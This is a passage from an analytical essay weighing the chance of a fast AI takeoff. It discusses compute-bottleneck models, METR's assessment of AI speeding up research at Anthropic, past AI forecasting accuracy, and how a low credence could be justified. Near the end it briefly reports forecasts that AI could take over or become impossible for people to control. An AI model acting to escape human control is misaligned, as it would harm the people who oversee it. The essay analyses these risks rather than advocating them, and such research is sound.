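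A lot depends on the range Davidson and Houlden chose for *r*. They spread its probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the end points alone determine the chance that *r* is above 1, which is 58%. Halving both end points, to 0.2 and 1.8, would cut that chance to 27%. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact figures, so a doubter who prefers the lower range isn't contradicting any strong evidence.

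The results also assume full automation and no pauses to check the new systems or deal with legal risks. Someone who accepts the 20% figure but sees only a 50% chance of those conditions arising by 2035 should give ten years of progress in one year about a 10% chance by then.

### Will AI researchers run out of computing power?

The best-known objection to the model is that AI research needs experiments, and experiments need computing power. Adding researchers speeds up research only until there aren't enough chips to run their experiments. Millions of automated researchers might therefore spend most of their time waiting to test their ideas, even if the ideas were excellent.

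Davidson sets out a precise version in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). It uses a formula from economics with a "constant elasticity of substitution", which means that one number controls how well each input can replace the other:

*Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)*

Here *Y* is the pace of software progress, *K* is computing power, *L* is cognitive labour, and α is now the weight on computing power. If the substitution parameter ρ is negative, the inputs are complements, and a shortage of one limits what the other can do. If *K* stays at 1 while *L* grows without limit, *L^ρ* shrinks to zero and *Y* can never rise above α^(1/ρ). With equal weights and a ρ of −0.2, that limit is 0.5^(−5), or 32, so unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up progress only about 30-fold.

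The middle column below shows the pace with 900 times as much labour as now, equivalent to replacing each researcher with 30 copies who think 30 times as fast.

| ρ | Pace with 900 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 times | No limit |
| −0.1 | 17 times | 1,024 times |
| −0.2 | 10 times | 32 times |
| −0.4 | 5 times | 6 times |
| −1 | 2 times | 2 times |

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, cited an estimate for American manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of −0.4, which would make an explosion end early. Davidson reports that economists' estimates for other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap the speed-up between 2-fold and 100-fold. Progress would slow again as it neared the cap because improvements also get harder to find.

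The weights matter as much as ρ. When ρ is −0.2, the cap is 32 if computing power has a weight of 0.5, about 410 if the weight is 0.3, and 6 if it is 0.7.

Davidson gives several reasons to expect a weaker bottleneck in AI research than in a factory. The economic studies usually cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many factors of ten. They also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not of making workers cleverer or faster at thinking. Over longer periods the estimates move closer to zero, perhaps because firms reorganize to make better use of whatever they have plenty of, and fast-thinking AI might reorganize its research in days.

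His most important reply is that researchers need experiments, and computing power is only a means of running them. If better software halves the computing power an experiment needs, the company can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. Both inputs then double, and in this formula that doubles the output whatever the value of ρ, so the bottleneck would disappear.

A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest models are informative, and that these don't get cheaper because the largest models keep growing. Davidson responds that the number of such experiments the world could afford fell over the previous decade, but software progress didn't slow.

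Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the bottleneck with data on staff, wages and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for various years from 2014 to 2024. If staff and computing are good replacements for each other, a company should switch heavily to whichever becomes cheaper. They report the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), which is below 1 if there is a hard bottleneck and above 1 if there isn't.

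When Whitfill and Wu counted raw computing power, they estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which implies that chips and researchers replace each other easily. When they counted how many experiments close to the size of the largest models each company could run, they got −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the result is statistically compatible with zero, which would make extra researchers useless without extra experiments. The estimates conflict because computing power was getting cheaper over this period while each experiment at the largest scale was getting more expensive. Whitfill and Wu lean towards the second estimate but don't put much weight on it. They had to guess how much computing power each company used for research by applying a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024 to every company in every year.

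Anson Ho of Epoch AI and Whitfill have since argued that the available data are too weak to settle the matter and that settling it will take experiments. A company could, for example, give similar research teams very different amounts of computing power and compare what they discover.

Davidson guesses that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, mainly because he rejects values that imply progress could never go more than ten times faster. He finds such a cap implausible after talking to researchers about what they could do with unlimited labour. That is an intuition about a situation nobody has been in, and he admits that a sceptic could accept the low cap. He also suggests that differences within this range matter little early on, although in the table the pace with 900 times the labour is already three times higher at 0 than at −0.2. Forethought gives a tentative 10 to 40% chance of an explosion that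 raises effective computing power at least 100,000-fold in under a year despite the bottleneck.

### Do improvements get harder to find too quickly?

David Thorstad, who asked effective altruists for extraordinary evidence, argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that the claim of an intelligence explosion needs it too. He also gives more specific reasons for doubt, including bottlenecks and the physical limits on energy and chips. His best evidence is that ideas have become harder to find. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for decades, but keeping this up took roughly 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. If this trend continues, a machine that is better at research may still make slower progress.

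The feedback model already accounts for ideas getting harder to find through β, so the question is whether they get harder fast enough to prevent an explosion. In Thorstad's example, they didn't. The number of researchers grew 18-fold, or about four doublings, while transistor density doubled about 20 times. That is around five doublings of output per doubling of input, more than enough for acceleration if denser chips did the research themselves. They don't, and AI software may behave differently. But an explosion is possible even if each improvement takes more work than the last, so a doubter needs evidence that *r* is below 1.

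Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows slowly relative to the resources behind it. Exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly linear gains in tasks such as playing chess. This is a good reason not to assume that ten times the computing power makes a machine ten times as clever. It is less clear how strongly it counts against a fast takeoff, because whether gains look linear depends on the scale used to measure them. Chess ratings are built so that a 400-point lead makes the stronger player a 10 to 1 favourite and an 800-point lead a 100 to 1 favourite, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning.

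In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam calculates that AI's self-improvement would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself, let alone run away. On a scale where 1 is the strength needed to sustain it, his estimate is between 0.1 and 0.2. Davidson and Houlden's *r* has the same threshold, and their range starts at 0.4. If the two measures are comparable, Naam's estimate is below even their most pessimistic value.

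Naam expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology, but thinks much of AI's help may go into keeping up the current pace as progress gets harder. He asks for better data and acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. He also argued that there were no signs of acceleration so far, but METR reported some less than six weeks after he published his argument on 27 September 2026.

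### Data, and whether research can be scored

AI learns best when something can score its attempts automatically, as a proof checker can in mathematics. If AI research can't be scored this way, automating it could take much longer than in the feedback model.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. In his *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), his colleague Max Farrens reads him a criticism from Cindy Wu. Wu argues that before AI can improve its score on a measure, someone has to define a measure it can't game, and then build the data and practice tasks that go with it. She thinks this is most of the work of making AGI, and that Patel skips it by saying AI will automate the data as well.

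Patel answers that good measures already exist. Developers train language models to predict text, and they can check a model's predictions on text it hasn't seen. They could also test almost any kind of AI on how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematical problems it solves, or whether it can work out general relativity when trained only on writing from before 1700. A real advance should also show up on many measures at once. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, and it also turned out to be good at generating text and images.

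Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the improvement in the first stage of training than better designs did. Most of the gains from data came from better ways of filtering text and generating artificial text. Machine learning researchers can do that without expertise in any other field, and an AI that could replace them could do it too, so the finding doesn't clearly support Wu.

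This is a good answer for the first stage of training, which uses existing text. It is less convincing for the later stages, in which models practise tasks and someone has to decide what counts as doing them well. A doctor or an architect may know things about their work that no one has written down. The results can also be uneven. Patel says GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but can't edit his videos. He replies that GPT-6 is still better than GPT-3 at practically everything, and that the same broad improvement could happen again in a single year once AI is good at machine learning research.

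The tests Patel proposes also differ in how much computing power they need. Checking predictions on unseen text takes little, but a company would have to train a new model to learn whether a change to the method helps it rediscover general relativity. If the measures that are hardest to game are also the slowest and need the most computing power, the measurement problem becomes a shortage of computing power again.

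### What METR found at Anthropic

Most of this debate relies on data from before AI did much research. On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of whether AI was already speeding up work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the estimate for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied the company's internal figures on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of its models for the analysis. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR didn't try out the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could turn down individual requests.

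The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into a single score. METR's best estimate is that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including unreleased models made a big difference to this comparison. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue for a single jump followed by progress at the old rate.

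The interval is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. As Brinsa explains, other assumptions about how difficult the test questions are give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to the tests than its competitors' models.

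Based on all their evidence, including some they couldn't publish, most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and the staff didn't agree on AI's share.

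These figures help test how tight the compute bottleneck is. Davidson and Houlden assume that half of AI progress normally comes from software and that hardware progress has kept its old pace. On those assumptions, if overall progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI deserves 80% of the credit for the increase, AI has made software progress about 2.4 times as fast. With equal weights, a ρ of −1 caps the speed-up at 2, so METR's main estimate would rule out that value. The estimate for all developers wouldn't, because it implies a speed-up of only about 1.6.

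*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses similar reasoning to estimate how much AI must be speeding up each researcher. Cotra, who didn't work on the assessment, assumes that labour and computing power matter equally and that there is no hard bottleneck. Under those assumptions, researchers would have to work four to nine times faster to make software progress two to three times faster. She raises the figure to perhaps ten because the easy discoveries run out sooner at the higher pace. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence, and people's sense of their own speed is a poor guide to how quickly a company's models improve.

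Cotra thinks the acceleration could compound very quickly. But someone who believes in a fairly tight bottleneck should also expect a speed-up of this size at first. A 2.4-fold speed-up in software takes about 6 times the labour if ρ is 0 and about 9 times if it is −0.4, and we can't tell from METR's data which value is right. The next doubling would show the difference, because going from 2.4 to 4.8 means multiplying labour by another 4 if ρ is 0, but by about another 90 if it is −0.4. METR's findings are therefore strong evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but much weaker evidence about whether the process will run away.

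*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But METR also reported that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life". People are still directing the work, so Anthropic hasn't reached the point at which Davidson and Houlden's model begins. The tests mostly use tasks with clear answers, so Wu's worry about measurement applies to them too.

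Readers can't check much of this. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other developers go faster. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks among the missing items, and readers would need those to estimate *r* or ρ.

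Anthropic controlled which evidence the public could see, but METR saw the hidden evidence and kept control of its own conclusions, so the redactions don't warrant quite the same discount as an advocate's selective evidence. How much weight METR's report deserves depends on how likely METR would have been to report a doubling if there hadn't been one. In its favour, Mowshowitz says that the team hadn't expected substantial acceleration. However, METR admits that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and it has a reason not to offend the companies it depends on for access. One team member had also turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

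METR contradicted its host, Anthropic, on at least one point. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

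## How have past low credences about AI progress turned out?

Someone who gives fast takeoff a 2% chance is trusting their own judgment about bottlenecks and past trends. How accurate people with similar doubts have been is some evidence about how far to trust that judgment. There are now enough past forecasts for a rough check, though most concern test scores, company revenues and mathematical problems, not takeoff itself.

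### The 2022 tournament

The most carefully organized record of past AI forecasts comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either superforecasters (people with an excellent record on short-range questions about politics and economics) or experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, participants made individual forecasts and refined them in teams over four stages. The institute rewarded good explanations as well as accuracy.

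The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction or reduce the population to below 5,000 by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12% and about 2%.

This gap persisted through four months of discussion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few people changed their minds, although they could earn money by persuading others. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say this would be puzzling if participants had been sifting the evidence methodically, but less so if they were looking to confirm what they already believed and felt freer to do so when no result could embarrass them for decades. In support, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk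 made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future.

The experts weren't a random sample of their fields. According to comments under the institute's announcement, about 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 51% dropped out of the tournament, compared with 19%. In a survey of the public cited in another comment, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people were asked for odds instead of percentages. A member of the institute's staff replied that this probably affected the participants less. Still, it is a reason not to read much into the exact size of a very small estimate.

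### How the near-term forecasts did

By mid-2025, events had settled 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI actually achieved:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
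| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

In July 2025, AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Both groups had underestimated AI progress on all four questions, superforecasters by more.

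Across all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts' median forecasts were further off. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. So the experts were more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate because they expected faster technical progress in both fields.

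Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Many of the low credences in the tournament therefore turned out well.

Like the Olympiad forecast, later forecasts about AI have mostly underestimated its progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate was that AI would first solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. AI solved one of the Millennium problems in September 2026, and a mathematician working with Claude proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November. Todd had argued in early 2025 that there was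 a significant chance of AGI by 2030, yet gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem like this by December 2027.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits a forecast she made in January 2026. Her median guess was that, by the end of the year, the best model would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. By early March, the estimate for a new model was already about 12 hours. That estimate was very uncertain, with a range of 5 to 66 hours, but she concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative.

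### How a scoring rule treats a confident miss

A scoring rule turns a probability and an outcome into a penalty. The Brier score squares the difference between the two, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who says 2% gets a penalty of (1 − 0.02)², or about 0.96, if the event happens. The logarithmic score is −log₂ *q*, where *q* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. This is the number of times you have to halve 1 to get to *q*.

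| Credence | Brier penalty if the event happens | Logarithmic penalty if it happens | Logarithmic penalty if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 2.3 | 0.32 |
| 2% | 0.96 | 5.6 | 0.029 |
| 0.02% | 0.9996 | 12.3 | 0.0003 |

With either rule, you minimize your expected penalty by stating your real credence. If an event has a 10% chance of happening, the expected logarithmic penalty is 0.47 for someone who says 10%, 0.59 for someone who says 2%, and 1.23 for someone who says 0.02%.

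The Brier penalty can't exceed 1, so a miss at 0.02% is penalized barely more than a miss at 2%. Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty more than doubles. Someone who says 0.02% instead of 2% gets a slightly smaller logarithmic penalty each time the event doesn't happen, but would need about 230 non-events to make up for the extra penalty from one miss. Someone who says 2% instead of 20% would need about 11. The logarithmic penalty is infinite when something given a credence of zero happens, which is another argument for Cromwell's rule.

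On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' 2.3% gets a Brier penalty of 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% gets 0.84. The logarithmic penalties are 5.4 and 3.5 bits. The experts' forecast was better, but it also scored badly.

Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked this way, because nobody can look up the outcome yet. For questions beyond 2030, the tournament used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting what the other participants will say. Superforecasters did better at this than experts, and in both groups the people with the best scores gave lower risks. These scores may be only weak evidence for the lower numbers. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small community whose members have often discussed forecasts with each other. Reciprocal scoring also can't penalize a mistake that everyone makes. If the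 institute had used it for the Olympiad question, a participant who correctly guessed that superforecasters would say 2.3% would have scored well on predicting that group, whatever AI went on to do.

### A miss by people who expected fast progress

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then advances to superintelligence during 2027. Few forecasters have taken fast takeoff more seriously, but in 2026 the group too gave a very low probability to something that seems to have happened.

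Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's November report on Anthropic implies AI had sped up AI progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Their project had published forecasts from its mathematical model less than three months earlier. The model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November, even with the most aggressive settings, which were those of Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*.

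This miss is less clear-cut than the Olympiad one, where the gold medal result is undisputed. At the low end of METR's range, with overall progress 1.3 times as fast as before and AI responsible for 80% of the increase, AI's contribution is a factor of only 1.24.

The project's dates had been moving all year. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning AI so good that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. These are the median dates of two of the authors:

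| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In April, Kokotajlo and Lifland explained that AI had improved at coding faster than they expected. Both had shortened their estimates of the doubling time for the length of coding tasks AI can do, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo had also reduced the task length he required of an Automated Coder, from three years of a person's work to one, after seeing what a new model could do.

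The November update is about a harder milestone, a "Superhuman AI Researcher", which is reached when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. By November all the authors thought it would probably happen in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down.

Lifland and colleagues considered both bad parameter values and flaws in the model's structure as possible causes of the error, but they call the analysis highly preliminary and draw no strong conclusions. An earlier revision looks relevant because it lowered the speed-ups the team expected from AI before it could fully automate coding, which they then underestimated. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) had moved full coding automation three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027*, in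 large part because of that change.

They had also become more confident shortly before the miss. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, found it encouraging that three ways of estimating when an Automated Coder would arrive gave similar dates. But all three fed into the same model, so they could agree even if the rest of that model was wrong.

The new dates deserve some caution for a similar reason. One of the methods behind them keeps the old model and discards every simulated future that doesn't match METR's estimate. Under Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than 4% of the futures remain, and such a poor match is a sign that the model may be wrong. The new dates also draw on simpler extrapolations, most of which point to the second half of 2027 or to mid-2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027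 at somewhat under 50%, and thinks many people who changed their forecasts in November were catching up on evidence they should have used months earlier.

### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

A year earlier, the same group had forecast faster progress than occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that the quantities tracked in the AI 2027 scenario were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would reach 85% by mid-2025, but it was 74.5%. OpenAI became worth $500 billion about four months later than predicted, but its revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

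The 65% depends on how you combine the predictions. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives 75%, although Lifland and Kokotajlo consider that a worse measure. More data also raised the grade, to roughly 75% in July and between 70 and 90% in August. Todd notes that in September 2026 Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year, compared with $38 billion for the leading company in the scenario.

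Other forecasters overestimated SWE-bench scores too. Respondents to a survey about 2025 expected a score of 88% by the end of the year, but the best model got 81%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* calls this slightly puzzling, because the arguments for a score near 90% still look broadly right, and suggests the gap might just be chance.

Todd found that AI company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. A good rule would have been to expect whatever they predicted for the next six months to take six to 18 months. Most forecasters also correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now.

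### How much does a miss prove?

A well-calibrated forecaster who gives a 2% chance to each of 20 independent events still has a 33% chance of seeing at least one of them happen, and people will mostly remember that forecast.

When an event that a forecaster thought unlikely happens, it is still evidence that they are overconfident. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that events a forecaster gives 2% actually happen 10% of the time, and a 90% chance that they happen 2% of the time. If one of these events happens, your credence that the forecaster is overconfident should rise to 36%, because the event was five times as likely if they were. A second, independent event of this kind would raise it to 74%.

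The four AI results in the tournament weren't independent, because they all depended on how fast language models would improve. If we treat each result as a yes-or-no event and wrongly assume independence, the chance of all four is 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' numbers and 1 in 500 on the experts', a likelihood ratio of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI. At the other extreme, a single surprise might have caused all four. The chance of all four could then be as high as the chance of the least likely result, which is 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts, giving a likelihood ratio of less than 4. The truth is presumably somewhere in between, so the results favour the experts, but by much less than if they had been independent.

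The AI Futures Project predicted progress that was too fast one year and too slow the next, so its forecasts were probably too narrow. Spreading credence over a wider range of outcomes would correct this, and doing so usually raises very low credences, including a 2% credence in fast takeoff.

It's harder to say whether being right about benchmarks makes someone a better judge of takeoff. In the tournament, accuracy on the near-term questions barely correlated with people's views on long-term risks. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, thinks the record on AI's abilities favours those who expect superintelligence soon over many of their critics, but remains sceptical about how quickly and drastically AI will change the world. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR's findings are evidence only about the automation of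 AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take a long time usually think the delay will come after AI research is automated, for example because AI will need data from other fields that is slow to collect.

What doubters should learn from the record therefore depends on their reasons for doubt. Someone who held a 2% credence because they thought AI was decades away from solving famous mathematical problems now needs a new argument. A doubter who instead expects a shortage of computing power for experiments to slow AI research down has learned much less, because an Olympiad gold doesn't test that prediction.

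The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One that bears more directly on the dispute is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

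## What would justify a low credence in a fast AI takeoff today?

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is one of the better-known sceptics about fast takeoff, but he still gives it a 10 to 20% chance within three years. Someone who gives it 2% therefore needs reasons for doubt beyond Erdil's.

Erdil gave this estimate while talking with Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, November 2026). They were discussing a "software-only singularity" (a software intelligence explosion) that gives perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak for a high credence in this. Kokotajlo's credence is above 50%.

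### How far apart are the forecasters?

Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 would take someone from 20% (odds of 1 to 4) to 50% (even odds). An observation would have that ratio if it had an 80% chance of turning up when an intelligence explosion is coming and a 20% chance when it isn't. Someone at 2% would need a ratio of about 12 to reach 20%, and 49 to reach 50%. Measured by the strength of evidence needed to move between their views, a sceptic at 20% is closer to Kokotajlo than to a doubter at 2%.

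New evidence wouldn't necessarily bring the two sides together. If Kokotajlo started at exactly 50% and accepted the same likelihood ratio of 4, he would move to 80%. For the two to agree, one would have to change their mind about the existing evidence or the prior.

Erdil's view has changed a lot. When Patel interviewed him and Tamay Besiroglu in 2025, they expected AGI to take another three decades. According to the description of the episode, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, they didn't think an intelligence explosion was plausible.

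In 2018, Christiano gave about a 30% chance to a fast takeoff by his economic definition, with no deadline. In Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he gives a similar probability, about one in three, to a different claim, that superintelligence will arrive within a year if developers don't slow down. By superintelligence he means AI so much better than people at almost everything that they would have very little chance of competing with it or controlling it.

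These forecasts are easy to confuse because they are about different events:

| Forecaster and date | What would have to happen | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2018 | The economy doubles within one year before it has doubled over any four-year period | About 30% |
| Erdil, November 2026 | A software-only singularity within three years | 10–20% |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | The same | Over 50% |
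| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence within a year, without a slowdown | About 33% |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 | 35–65% |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | AI that can fully automate AI research during 2027 | Somewhat under 50% |

The last forecast covers only the start of a takeoff. The two above it give only a date for superintelligence, but they imply a fast takeoff on the classic definition. AI can't yet replace the researchers at a leading company, so for superintelligence to arrive by the end of 2027, AI would have to get there from human level in about a year or less.

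Christiano also puts the risk of AI taking over within the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. He sees a 50% chance of a disastrous outcome if developers press ahead as fast as they can, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026). These forecasts are about what powerful AI would do, so someone who expects AI to be easy to control can reject them and still think a fast takeoff is likely.

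### What do the sceptics doubt?

The philosopher Dan Williams divides what believers in a fast takeoff expect into three claims. The first is that AI will soon automate most AI research, which will dramatically speed up progress. The second is that this will quickly produce superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best people at virtually every cognitive task. The third is that superintelligence will transform the world very soon after it arrives. The first claim combines two, because AI could take over research without speeding it up much. So there are four things to doubt: automated research, acceleration, superintelligence and rapid social change.

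Williams defends what he calls "responsible AI scepticism". A responsible sceptic accepts that AI is improving rapidly, doesn't predict that progress is about to stall, and doesn't assume that human abilities depend on something machines could never copy. But the sceptic thinks that research may speed up less than believers expect, that superintelligence may be more uneven and less powerful, and that the effects on society may be more gradual.

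One of Williams's reasons for a low credence is a low prior. Crazy things rarely happen, and believers are predicting the largest and fastest transformation in history within a few years. The low prior is a good reason to doubt rapid social change, since no earlier technology has transformed the whole world that quickly, but a much weaker reason to doubt that AI will automate AI research, because machines have taken over many kinds of work before. There is also strong evidence to weigh against the prior. Williams notes that the length of software tasks AI can complete has doubled every three to four months since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019.

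Williams concedes that no sceptical argument he knows of is decisive. Sceptics must therefore allow that the believers might be right, and he thinks this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions. He gives no number, but his concession is compatible with a credence of 5% and hard to reconcile with one of 0.02%.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They mainly doubt that society will change rapidly, because they think people and organizations will limit the pace. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, while clinical trials continue to take years. They also ask whether regulators could make testing faster, perhaps by doing more of it in computer simulations.

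They contrast this view with "technological determinism", the belief that superintelligence will easily overcome such obstacles. They attribute this belief to many AI company leaders and, more surprisingly, to some of the industry's strongest critics. The disagreement predates the latest models. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Narayanan and Kapoor, compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but are nothing like a separate species.

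In 2025 Erdil had almost the opposite doubts. He and Besiroglu rejected an intelligence explosion but were convinced that AI would eventually make the economy double every year or two. So two people can both call themselves sceptics about fast takeoff while each believes what the other doubts. Naam mainly doubts acceleration.

Almost every discussion of AI safety that the economist Noah Smith comes across is about whether an intelligence explosion is near and whether to slow AI down to prevent one. He has become increasingly sceptical that this is the right discussion to have. If he is right, it matters much less whether a credence in fast takeoff should be 2% or 20%. AI could also become dangerous over fifteen years of steady progress, so a low credence in fast takeoff doesn't by itself justify a low credence in serious harm.

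### A worked example

Take the hypothesis that a software intelligence explosion will produce AI better than top experts at virtually everything by the end of 2029. Three things have to happen:

1. AI becomes able to do all the work of the researchers at a leading AI company.
2. Given that, AI progress speeds up to at least three years' worth in one year.
3. Given both, the faster progress continues for long enough, and across enough fields, to produce superintelligence.

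Suppose a doubter gives these steps 60%, 50% and 50%. The numbers are illustrative, but the second is a little below the 60% that Davidson and Houlden's simulations gave for the same speed-up. Multiplying the doubter's three numbers gives 15%, in the middle of Erdil's range. The doubter can therefore be quite sure there won't be a fast takeoff by 2030 without thinking any single step is unlikely.

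Lower credences require much more:

| Overall credence | Chance of each step, if all three are equal |
|---|---|
| 50% | 79% |
| 15% | 53% |
| 5% | 37% |
| 1% | 22% |
| 0.02% | 6% |

A doubter at 15% satisfies the engagement norm fairly easily, because they have given the arguments for the hypothesis a lot of weight. To justify 1%, they need good evidence against all three steps, or overwhelming evidence against one. If the first two steps stay at 60% and 50%, the third has to fall to about 3%.

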